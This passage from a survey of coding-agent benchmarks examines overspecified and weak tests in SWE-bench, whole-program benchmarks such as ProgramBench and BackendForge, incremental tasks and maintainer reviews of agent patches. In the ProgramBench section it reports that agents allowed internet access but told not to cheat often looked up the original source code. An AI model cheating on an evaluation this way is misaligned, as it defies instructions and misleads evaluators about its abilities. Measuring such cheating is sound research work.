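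The relaxed tests for flagged tasks can be too loose. The one for pylint accepts any absolute path that contains the program's name, except the old location and folders directly in the home directory. A patch that stored data in `/tmp/pylint` would therefore pass, although nothing in the issue supports that location. Many of the 1,331 patches are probably correct, but Aggarwal and Hu inspected too few to say how many, and they treat the total as an upper limit.

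If all of them counted, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. The forced control would add only 2 to 6. The original tests would then have rejected 8 to 14% of each submission's correct patches, assuming the patches they accepted were also correct.

### The gap as a formal relation

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, calls the same problem a specification-oracle gap. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's result is right, which here is the tests. Ding says the gap exists when passing the tests can require information that the task description never states, such as the name of a constant, the path of a module or an exact message.

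The notation in Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, helps make the relation exact. Write B(T) for the behaviour that the tests demand, B(P) for the behaviour that the task requires, and B(G) for everything the human fix does. B(P) includes what the description states and what follows from it together with the repository's documented behaviour. In a well-formed task,

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

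The tests then check only for behavior that the task requires, and the human fix has all of that behavior plus some that its author happened to choose. An overspecified test breaks the first relation by checking for behavior that is in B(G) but not in B(P), so the human fix passes but another correct solution may fail. A test that is too weak preserves the relation but leaves part of B(P) unchecked.

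Taking the repository away shrinks B(P) but leaves B(T) the same, so some tests that were fair in an existing system become overspecified.

### Names that no agent could have known

Ding measured the gap with a program that reads tests in five languages and classifies every name, path and fixed value they depend on. On held-out cases, 89.2% of the dependencies it reported were real, and it found 92.9% of those that existed. Ding applied it to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 graded milestones, with 35 published agent runs. In 25 milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that the description didn't state and an agent couldn't infer.

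As in the Train-Ticket case, one missing name can stop every test in a unit of code that compiles together. Units with a hidden dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, while similar units without one failed in 48.4%. If the two groups were otherwise equally hard, the hidden names made agents fail about three fifths of the units they would have passed.

The units being compared may not have been equally hard, so Ding also ran an experiment. Ding withheld a single hidden name from the human solution and tried to compile the tests, which failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases. The rest of the solution was unchanged, so the missing name alone caused these failures. The experiment doesn't show how many of the agents' failed submissions were otherwise correct, and agents fail nearly half of the comparable units for other reasons.

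Agents still passed almost a fifth of the runs on units with a hidden dependency. Some of the names may have been easier to infer than the program judged, and agents may have guessed or remembered others. Ding found that these tests favour agents that reproduce the original project's names, which fits OpenAI's evidence on memory.

In four other benchmarks, the share of tasks with a gap between the description and the tests varied widely. A third or more of the tasks had one when release notes or a model's summary served as the specification, but almost none did when the builders had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. The rate therefore seems to depend mostly on how carefully someone compared the description with the tests. This is not specific to existing repositories, so a benchmark that starts from an empty directory could be fairer than SWE-bench if its builders made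 that comparison carefully.

One remedy is to add the missing details to the description, and Ding has released such additions for the affected tasks. But added details can change how much the agent knows when it starts. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) discusses this problem in the many benchmarks that now supply names or requirements taken from the human solution. An agent given a complete list of functions to write, for example, no longer has to decide how to divide up the work. Loosening the test instead avoids giving the design away, but it may let wrong code pass.

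### Effects on rankings

The two papers seem to disagree about whether overspecified tests change how agents rank. Ding found that the ranking was robust to removing the affected tests, although scores within individual repositories shifted. Aggarwal and Hu found that 28 of 30 submissions would change rank, by up to ten places, if every patch that passed a relaxed test counted.

The second result is less dramatic than it sounds because the 30 submissions originally lay within 43 tasks of one another and several were tied, so a few tasks could move an agent several places. The old and new orders in Aggarwal and Hu's results still have a rank correlation of about 0.87, where 1 would mean identical orders. The last-place submission stayed last, and the top four stayed in the top six.

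But some changes in rank are large enough to mislead a buyer. GPT-5.2 in mini-swe-agent gained 60 tasks, more than any other submission, and rose from joint 23rd to joint 14th. An agent called JoyCode gained only 33 and fell from joint 14th to 24th.

The two studies also made different corrections. Removing a test treats every agent alike, while regrading raises the scores of agents whose rejected patches were good, or at least good enough to pass the looser test. Regrading should therefore change the rankings more. The results suggest that large leaderboard differences usually remain after correction, but that a lead of two or three points on Verified could easily be due to the tests.

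### Tests that accept wrong code

Several studies show that benchmark tests accept some wrong patches as well as rejecting some correct ones, so published scores can be too high or too low. The tests in pull requests often let through patches that don't resolve the issue, so Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built UTBoost, which uses a language model to study a project and write extra tests. *SWE-ABS* also generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them. Its stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted, about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

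In a sample of 100 of the rejected patches, 46% had faulty logic and 29% fixed the main case but missed related ones. Another 13% confused data types, such as text and numbers. Some of these type errors might be harmless, since the Django patch that stored 255 as text instead of a number produced identical HTML.

Comparing a patch's behaviour with that of the human fix isn't a reliable way to identify wrong code either. The tool PatchDiff searches for inputs on which the two behave differently. According to Yao and colleagues, the PatchDiff reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined as incorrect, and they couldn't decide about most of the rest. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that another audit rejected 26.8% of patches that had passed every test in Verified. That audit also required patches to behave the same as the human fix, so the figure may include patches whose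 differences are harmless.

Yao and colleagues built TestJack to avoid this. It takes requirements from the task description and uses the human fix only as a check. One agent breaks the description into separate requirements, looks for any that the submitted code may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. A test is kept only if the human fix passes it and the submitted code fails it. A second agent then discards tests that require anything the description doesn't specify. A submission counts as wrong only if at least one test remains.

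Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 accepted submissions from five benchmarks, including Verified and Pro, and rejected 1,545 of them (34.4%). These rejections would lower the overall resolved rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. One rejected submission had to produce a smaller compressed file. It cut off the end of a valid file, which made the file unreadable, but it passed because the official test compared only the lengths.

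The 33.2% isn't a corrected score, because TestJack re-examined only submissions that had passed and so could only lower the resolved rate. Its verdicts also depend on a model's reading of the requirements, which may be wrong. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four coding agents on writing checks from specifications, and none produced faithful checks for more than 63% of 291 tasks. False alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification. Requiring the human fix to pass every check removes some bad checks, but not those that require an arbitrary choice the human fix happened to make.

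Some accepted patches have faults that no functional test would detect, and METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

One agent's score can be corrected for both kinds of error. The top submission in the *SWE-ABS* study scored 78.8%, or 394 tasks. The TRAE agent in Aggarwal and Hu's list has the same score, so the two are probably the same submission. It failed the stronger tests on 83 of those tasks and passed the relaxed tests on 45 others. If both corrections were right in every case, it truly solved 356 tasks, or 71.2%, and the original tests rejected about 13% of its correct patches and accepted about 58% of its wrong ones. Both corrections probably go too far, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that this agent's published score was too high even though the original tests also rejected dozens of its valid solutions.

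## Benchmarks that build whole programs, at once or in steps

An agent that builds a whole program from an empty directory chooses its own files, classes and functions, so tests usually can't rely on internal names. Instead, the task specifies an interface, such as a command line or a web API, and the tests check only what passes through it. FeatureBench's from-scratch level is an exception, because its tests import functions by name. Testing through an interface avoids most of the arbitrary requirements that auditors found in repository benchmarks. The scores are still hard to interpret, since the best published results on four whole-program benchmarks range from 0 to 78.

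### Four benchmarks and their boundaries

Lu and colleagues took ProjDevBench's 20 problems from an online judge, a website that runs and grades students' programs automatically. The agent gets a description of the program and its input and output formats. The judge runs the program on test inputs, with limits on time and memory. Agents get between 2 and 18 submissions, depending on the problem, and the judge returns a verdict such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded" for each one. These tests account for 80% of the score. The other 20% comes from a code review that looks for problems tests can't detect, such as the use of forbidden libraries.

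Most of ProjDevBench's 20 problems seem to come with a partial codebase, so it is less of a from-scratch benchmark than it appears. The overall scores match the separate scores for problems with and without starting code only if 15 problems have it and five do not. On those five, Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.47 on the tests in the Cursor harness and 35.53 in Gemini CLI, with one attempt at each problem.

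*RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build 30 web services, 22 in Python and 8 in Java, each from a README that describes the service, including its addresses and data formats. The graders start the finished service and send it requests. In the best cases, every service started and 73.91% of the required operations existed, but the top scores for correct behaviour were 23.67% in Python and 21.45% in Java. The paper labels these scores Pass@1, which usually means the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. With eight Java services and one attempt each, that share would be a multiple of 12.5%, so the figures are probably average shares of tests passed.

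*BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the service's interface more exactly. The agent receives a written specification and an OpenAPI contract, a machine-readable list of every operation with its parameters and possible replies. The service must be in Python, but the agent chooses the framework, storage and internal design. Guo and colleagues based the 56 tasks on real open-source applications and rewrote their interfaces and rules so that a model couldn't simply reproduce code from its training data.

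In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program that it can run but not read.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What the tests can reach | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProjDevBench | A description, plus part of the code in 15 of 20 problems | Output, running time and memory use | 77.85 out of 100, including the code review |
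| RepoGenesis | A README with addresses and data formats | Replies from the running service | 23.67% (Python) and 21.45% (Java), probably of tests |
| BackendForge | A specification and an OpenAPI contract | Replies from the running service | 28.6% of tasks with every test passed |
| ProgramBench | Documentation and the original program, execute-only | Printed output, exit codes and files | 0% of tasks in the original paper; GPT-5.5 solved one soon after |

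Newer models have since replaced the ones behind these results.

### ProgramBench step by step

Yang and colleagues started with 200 open-source projects, from small utilities to the database SQLite and the media converter FFmpeg. The median project has 8,635 lines of code. For each project, an agent compiled the program, studied it and its source code, and wrote tests. Each test runs the program on an input and checks the text it prints, its exit code (a number that reports success or failure) or the files it creates. The agent measured which lines of source code its tests reached and kept adding tests for the rest.

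A test was kept only if the original program passed it every time and a dummy program failed it. An automatic checker also flagged weak tests, such as those that look only at the exit code, and the agent revised them. Before the final filter, the dummy passed an average of 3.7% of the tests with the checker and 18.5% without it. The microservice experiment had no such check. The median task had 770 tests in the end.

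The agent starts with the compiled program, its documentation and any files it couldn't reasonably make itself, such as sample images. File permissions let it run the program but not read it, so it can't use tools that turn compiled programs back into readable code. It has no internet access and is limited to 1,000 steps and six hours. It writes new source code in any language and a script to build the program. The grader runs that script and then the hidden tests.

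ProgramBench agents can run the original program, so the task isn't quite generation from requirements alone. If the documentation says that an option sorts the output but not what happens to ties, an agent can run the original on two equal entries and look, where an agent with only a written specification would have to guess. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task benchmark with the same design, describes the documentation as only part of the specification and says the agent has to infer the rest from experiments. Four models that Yang and colleagues studied closely spent 23 to 34% of their actions on the original program.

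Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a median of 868 commands per task, while GPT-5.4 ran 17. Agents chose to submit in 98.1% of runs, so the limits rarely mattered. Some agents may therefore have scored low because they stopped early, rather than because they couldn't have done better.

No model fully solved a task in the original experiment. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. On 12 May 2026, six days after the paper's date, Lieret (2026), who helped build the benchmark, reported that GPT-5.5 had solved a first task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. Soon after the original experiment, a critic argued in *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* that the benchmark couldn't be solved at all. GPT-5.5's result disproves the strict form of that claim, but it doesn't show that the other 199 tasks are solvable.

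Yang and colleagues defend the tests by arguing that the agent can discover any expected behaviour by running the same command. Their audit found no test that uses an undocumented option. This is a good answer to the objection that the tests require hidden names, but a less convincing one to the objection that they require too much, because the agent doesn't know which commands the tests will run. The test writer could read the source code to see which branches it hadn't reached, while the agent has to think of every unusual case without seeing the code.

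With this many tests, even very small error rates can also greatly lower the resolved rate. If a rebuilt program had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, it would pass them all about once in 2,300 attempts. At 99.9%, it would pass them all 46% of the time. Failures may cluster, which would make passing every test more likely, but programs that mostly work can still have a resolved rate of zero.

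The tests can also miss faults. On 12 projects with their own behavioural tests, the generated tests covered more of the code than the developers' tests in six and less in six. Yang and colleagues write that the shortfall exceeded 10 percentage points on only two projects, but their table shows four. For Doxygen, a documentation generator, the generated tests covered 13% of the code. The tests don't measure speed or memory use, so a very slow copy could pass.

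Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15. The solutions are probably shorter partly because they lack some of the originals' functionality. But programs organised so differently would fail most of the original projects' unit tests even if they behaved the same way when run.

### Remembered and copied source code

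The original programs in ProgramBench are public, so models may have seen their source code in training. Yang and colleagues tried to make remembered code less useful by requiring agents to write in a different language from the original. Two Claude Opus models did worse, but all three GPT models gained 4.2%, and the others barely changed. These results don't show how much memory contributes, because a model can translate code it remembers, and the new language may be one it handles better.

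Vetto argues that a model that has seen a program's source can't necessarily reconstruct it from the program's observed behaviour. That may be true of many programs, but models recalled some fixes in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, so memory may sometimes help.

When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but told agents not to cheat, a panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks and about 20% of two other models' tasks. In most of the flagged runs, the agent had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of these models' tasks, so the rates are rough. Even so, a task doesn't test building without an existing implementation if the agent can download one.

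A ProgramBench score listed under Claude Fable 5 would probably be a score for Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic's safeguards can pass a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5, reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench.

### How a few more tests halved a score

BackendForge shows how much a resolved rate depends on the tests, even when the boundary and the code stay the same. Guo and colleagues had agents write 7,250 tests from the specifications and contracts before any reference implementation existed. For each task, a coding agent then built a reference service that passed the tests.

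Next, a test-writing agent looked for faults in those reference services. If a service failed a new test, a reviewing agent checked whether the specification or contract required the tested behaviour. For example, some APIs return an error when a user deletes something that doesn't exist, and others report success. A test should accept either response unless the contract specifies one. The reviewer rejected 113 tests for reasons like this. When it approved a test, the coding agent repaired the reference service and reran every earlier test.

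BackendForge kept new tests because its reference implementation failed them. Its tests are therefore less likely to require arbitrary choices made in the reference than SWE-bench's tests are to require arbitrary choices made in the human fixes.

The process added 640 tests, an increase of 8.8%, or about 11 per task. GPT-5.5 solved 31 of the 56 tasks under the original tests and 16 under the full set. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 33 to 10 and lost first place. GPT-5.5 would lose about half of its solved tasks even if it passed each new test 94% of the time, assuming the new tests were independent and evenly spread across tasks.

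The new tests mostly cover access rights, invalid input and changes to stored data, and none merely checks that an operation exists. Users would care about these things, such as whether one customer can read another's records. But the builders asked for tests likely to catch typical mistakes by language models, and kept only those that had caught a fault in a service written by one, so the tests aren't a neutral sample of such requirements. The reviewer was also a language model, and it may have approved some requirements that the contract doesn't clearly state.

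Guo and colleagues also let one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, run the hidden tests during development. It could see only whether its service had passed and, if not, the phase at which it had failed. With this feedback, it solved seven tasks instead of two. In one of its failures, it stopped after nine failed checks, although more were available.

### Why the scores can't be ranked together

The most obvious difference among these benchmarks is that some give partial credit while others report resolved rates. ProjDevBench gives partial credit, and the overall acceptance rate across its agents was only 27.38%. TestSuiteBench also reports a pass rate, finding that generated implementations pass 82% of reference tests. BackendForge and ProgramBench report resolved rates.

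Such measures can differ widely for the same code. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page has a leaderboard for a benchmark of how code quality declines in codebases that agents work on, with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. The top entry, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a "core" solve rate of 70.92%, an "isolated" rate of 32.14% and a "strict" rate of 14.29%. Agents can therefore appear to mostly succeed or mostly fail, depending on which rate is quoted.

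Benchmarks also differ in size and in how much help agents get. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 17.9% of BackendForge's tasks and none of ProgramBench's, although both benchmarks require a solution to pass every test and both used similar simple harnesses. BackendForge's contract lists each operation, while agents on ProgramBench must discover much of the behaviour themselves. The median ProgramBench task also has several times as many tests as the average BackendForge task. Unusually, ProjDevBench lets agents resubmit after a verdict, which probably raises its scores.

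Comparisons with repository benchmarks are even less reliable. A typical SWE-bench fix changes a few dozen lines of a working program, while a ProgramBench agent starts with no code of its own and has to reproduce the behaviour of a program thousands of lines long. The gap between the top scores on SWE-Bench Pro (80.3%) and BackendForge (28.6%) therefore doesn't measure the value of existing code.

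### Successive requests or one complete specification

Developers usually give an agent one request at a time rather than a full specification, so after the first request the agent's own earlier code becomes part of its context. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) compared this way of working with giving the agent all the requirements at once.

The tasks are sequences of 3 to 11 pull requests from six Python projects, and agents attempt each sequence in three ways. In the isolated version, each request starts from the human developers' code, with all earlier changes made correctly. In the successive version, the agent handles the requests in order and keeps its own code and the conversation. In the third version, the agent receives all the requests as one document, plans the work and then does it. The prompts always include the function signatures that the tests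 need, and agents see the output of failed tests and can try again.

The table gives the number of pull requests completed, out of 80, in the OpenHands harness:

| Model | Isolated, on human code | Successive, on its own code | One complete specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 35 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 35 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 45 | 39 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 25 | 22 |
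| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 35 | 26 | 30 |
| **Average** | **43.4** | **32.0** | **29.8** |

Three of the five models completed more pull requests when given successive requests, but the average difference is about two in 80. On a larger set of 276, the two models tested completed 71 and 101 in steps, against 69 and 89 from a single document. These results weakly favour working in steps. The difference in cost is clearer, since the single document cost 1.4 to 2.2 times as much per task on the smaller set.

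All of this work took place in large existing projects. A complete specification might help more when an agent starts from an empty directory, because the agent could design the whole program around requirements it would otherwise discover too late.

### Inherited defects and harder requirements

Agents completed 54% of the requests when they started from human code and 40% when they built on their own code. Shastry and colleagues conclude that isolated tests inflate success rates by as much as 20 percentage points, though "inflate" is a little unfair because isolated tests accurately measure how agents do on sound code. The comparison is still useful because the requests are the same in both conditions. Later requests may well be harder than earlier ones, but that can't explain the gap.

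Defects in the agent's earlier code can explain some of it, but the agent must also keep passing the tests from earlier requests, and the conversation grows longer. Gemini 3 Pro classified Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures in the successive version. In the largest group, with 20 failures, the agent worked on an earlier request instead of the current one. This can happen even if its earlier code is correct. In one case, the agent was supposed to fix a crash in the data library pandas, but it mistook test results left over from the first request in the sequence for its current task and rewrote that feature instead.

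An additional experiment with a different harness, Aider, comes closer to separating the causes. Shastry and colleagues cleared the conversation after each request, apparently while keeping the agent's code. The figures are the percentage of tests for new behaviour that passed:

| Model | Isolated | Successive, full conversation | Successive, conversation cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 24.3 | 7.2 | 20.8 |
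| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.5 | 21.4 | 37.8 |

Clearing the conversation recovered most of the loss for one model and nearly all of it for the other. If these averages are right, the long conversation caused far more of the loss than the inherited code did. But the published table contains a mistake, because the last condition's results for individual projects are identical to those for the single-document version and don't match the averages beside them. Aider also manages long conversations less well than OpenHands, so the share of the loss due to each cause could differ between the two tools.

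Studies that can't restart each step from correct code can use a simpler approach and compare conditional pass rates, meaning how often an agent passes a step after passing the previous one and how often after failing it. Earlier mistakes can cause a gap between the two rates, but so can differences in difficulty. Suppose an agent passes 90% of the steps in easy projects and 30% in hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and earlier mistakes have no effect. It would still pass 75% of second steps after a success and only 37.5% after a failure, because failures occur mostly in hard projects.

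FeatureArc's compilation failures are more direct evidence that defects carry over from earlier stages. When a missing name had appeared only in an earlier stage's specification, the agent had probably never written that part or had later removed it, so a fault from one stage caused a failure in another.

Snorkel AI's leaderboard points to a similar problem in more recent models. The isolated rate probably requires code to pass only the tests for the current checkpoint, while the strict rate also requires it to pass the tests from earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 63 of 196 checkpoints by the isolated standard and 28 by the strict one. If so, its new work was correct at the other 35, but something older was broken. The rates don't distinguish old faults that the agent never fixed from features it had just damaged. Inherited code can still affect the isolated rate, since the agent had to build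 on it. Snorkel AI ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first by the isolated rate, but GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting has a higher strict rate, 16.33%.

Code can also become harder to extend while still passing every test. Adnan and colleagues found that two agents' newly written services were simpler than the human originals. But Shastry and colleagues found that when agents kept extending code in three of their projects, complexity tended to grow faster than in the human versions. Complexity sometimes fell in the human versions, perhaps because the developers tidied up as they went. In Haystack, a library for AI applications, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven requests in the successive version, yet an automatic estimate of the work needed to clean up its code rose sharply towards the end.

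## Judgements by maintainers and tests on private code

Code added to an existing system can pass every test and still be unwelcome to the maintainers, the people responsible for the project. They also want code that follows the project's conventions and is easy to change later, which ordinary tests rarely check. Some researchers have asked maintainers to judge the code. Others have written tests for private company code or have hidden part of the context in conversations with colleagues.

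### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The agents used five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a human or an AI had written a patch, although they may have recognised some of the human-written patches from their projects' history.

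The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes as a baseline. Their projects had already merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each agent's merge rate by 0.68, so an agent with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score on average, and the raw rate was 34.9 points below it. Together, these two differences imply the averages in this table:

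| | All agent attempts | Agent patches that passed the tests | Human fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 80% of the way to a mergeable patch, in the maintainer's view | 34% | 59% | 85% |
| Accepted | 23% | 39% | 68% |

After adjustment, maintainers would merge about 58% of the agent patches that passed the tests. The human baseline is the least certain part of this estimate because it is based on only 47 fixes. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large even at the low end.

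The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the unusually high standards were the project's or the reviewer's.

Agents also had only one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. However, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. Newer models may also do better. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates over the period, but this result is weak. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

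METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used larger changes, for which the human solutions averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 tasks. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. Larger changes probably give an agent more chances to break a convention, but the two studies also had different reviewers and projects.

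### Broken behaviour and poor style

Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the issue, broke other code or was of poor quality. Users could notice the first two faults, and better tests might have caught them. Poor quality covers verbose code and departures from the project's standards, which functional tests can't detect.

Style explains only part of the gap. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many of the rejected patches had functional errors, and the maintainers' ratings of progress support this. Assuming every accepted patch was at least 80% finished, about a third of the rejected agent patches that had passed the tests were also at least 80% finished, compared with more than half of the rejected human fixes. So maintainers mostly rejected human fixes over details, while agents' patches usually needed more work.

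The mix of faults also varied by model. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's code barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but in many cases where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on code quality. A merge rate can therefore stay flat while an agent's code gets more reliable. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's further improvement was in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

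It's less clear how much poor style matters to whoever extends the code next. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of 20 successive requests from the histories of real projects. It found that agent-written code, once verified, was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. Problems came from mistakes that the agent hadn't noticed and then built on. This suggests that correctness matters more than elegance to the next agent. Elegance may matter more to a human maintainer who has to read the code, and 20 requests are few compared with the life of a large project.

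In the same study, agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code, so they cannot yet replace maintainers as reviewers. Maintainers can instead write their standards into the grading. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building tasks for FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition. Each task has a maintainer's rubric for deciding whether to merge a patch.

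### Where tests are stricter than maintainers

METR's main results assume that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. This suggests that maintainers would reject nearly all patches that fail the tests, though they often reject patches that pass as well.

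The audits of SWE-bench Verified give a very different impression. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened overspecified tests, 45 of the 106 tasks that one leading agent had failed (42%) became passes. If 42% of failed patches were valid, METR's maintainers should have found valid patches that failed the tests in about 11 of 27 issues.

The results differ partly because the two studies set different standards. A patch can do what the issue asks and still not be good enough to merge. If maintainers accepted valid patches that fail the tests at the same 39% rate as patches that pass, they would have accepted patches for only four or five of the 27 issues. The rest of the difference could come from METR's older models, whose failures were probably more often real, or from wrong code passing the loosened tests. METR's sample is also small and not random. With one case in 27, the true rate could be as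 high as 19%.

Maintainers are clearly more lenient than tests about arbitrary details, such as the name of a helper function that no other code uses. They are stricter about incomplete fixes and poor quality. METR's data suggest that this strictness lowered these five models' scores much more than the leniency raised them.

### Developers who use AI tools

METR also ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers, working on their own projects, could use AI on some tasks but not on others. They took longer when they had access to AI. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) compares this result with the rapid gains on benchmarks. The tools dated from early 2025, when the best models could resolve roughly half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR finds the slowdown somewhat less surprising now that it knows how many passing patches maintainers would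 send back.

The trial has become hard to repeat. In a progress report on its February 2026 follow-up, METR (2026) says that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on one task is no longer a good measure. Developers' expectations that AI would speed up certain work also complicated the study. METR is changing the design and exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of agents' transcripts.

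The trial measures people using tools, so it can't show how often an agent succeeds on its own. Developers can lose time using an agent that usually succeeds if its work takes long to check, and can save time using one that usually fails if it does the tedious part before failing.

### Ten tasks from private companies

Open-source projects are public, so a model may have learned their conventions in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks in production code that the company licensed from private businesses. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task eight times, for a total of 640 runs:

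| Model | Harness | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.2% |

In one task, a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. The tax service has test and live versions, and the right one depends on the business's account. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem but still issue the invoice.

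The instruction states these rules, but the agent must find out from the code how the system records each one. A mistake here is a real integration failure. For example, an agent that confused the two versions of the tax service could file test sales with the live version.

The scores are imprecise because there are only ten tasks. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80 runs (38.8%), but repeated runs of one task provide little evidence about how the agent would do on another. If success rates varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, which is plausible, the average would have a margin of error of more than 20 points in either direction. The top two models differ by only four successful runs.

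Specific Labs has a commercial interest in the result, since low scores make its private tasks look more valuable. The company requires that agents can reasonably discover any behaviour the tests check, but it also describes its prompts as slightly underspecified. Private code reduces contamination, but it also makes the grading harder to check. OpenAI's reviewers found many flawed tests in public benchmarks that had seemed sound, and outsiders can't audit code they can't see in the same way.

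The low scores also don't show that privacy itself makes the work harder, because Real-SWE has no public tasks of similar difficulty for comparison. In the microservice study, however, agents did worse on private projects in the incremental setting.

### Requirements that colleagues hold

Benchmarks usually put everything the agent needs to know into the task description or the repository, but real requests contain much less. *RealSWE* (Lee, 2026), a separate benchmark despite the name, found that 88% of real prompts contained a problem statement and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro. Rewriting 381 tasks from those benchmarks to resemble real requests lowered the resolved rate by an average of 6.4 points across seven models. Stating the desired behaviour and the reason for the request helped, but steps to reproduce the problem and details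 of the user's computer made no measurable difference.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) goes further by scattering the requirements around a simulated company of 26 colleagues, each with their own responsibilities and limited knowledge. Its 101 assignments each use a different real repository. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, a German article on the benchmark, the agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words and has eight hours. It can consult a project board, documents, chat logs and old code changes, but an average of six colleagues hold the decisive requirements. The human solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average.

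| Model | Tests for new behaviour passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Each assignment contains many requirements and counts as complete only if all its tests pass. Claude Opus 5.5 reported finishing 826 requirements, or about eight per assignment if it attempted each assignment once. Of these, 571 (69%) passed their tests. If failures were independent, all eight requirements in an assignment would pass about 5% of the time, close to the 7% of assignments the model completed.

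Some of the failures came from poor communication. Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right person first, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements its colleagues held. Colleagues asked it to wait 450 times, and in 153 of those cases it never followed up. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages and obtained about 2% of the information its colleagues had.

Missing information doesn't explain all the failures, though. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, it passed nearly 79% of the tests but still completed exactly eight assignments. With so few completions, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. But other evidence points to problems in the coding itself. Of Claude Opus 5.5's failed tests that could be traced to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement the agent knew, but tests that demand unstated details could account for some of these failures.

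In SWE-CoWork, a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the colleagues, so it tests how agents gather requirements from another model. Real colleagues might be more helpful or less patient. This affects the results with full requirements less, because the agent no longer depends on the colleagues' answers.

### Taking over a project partway through

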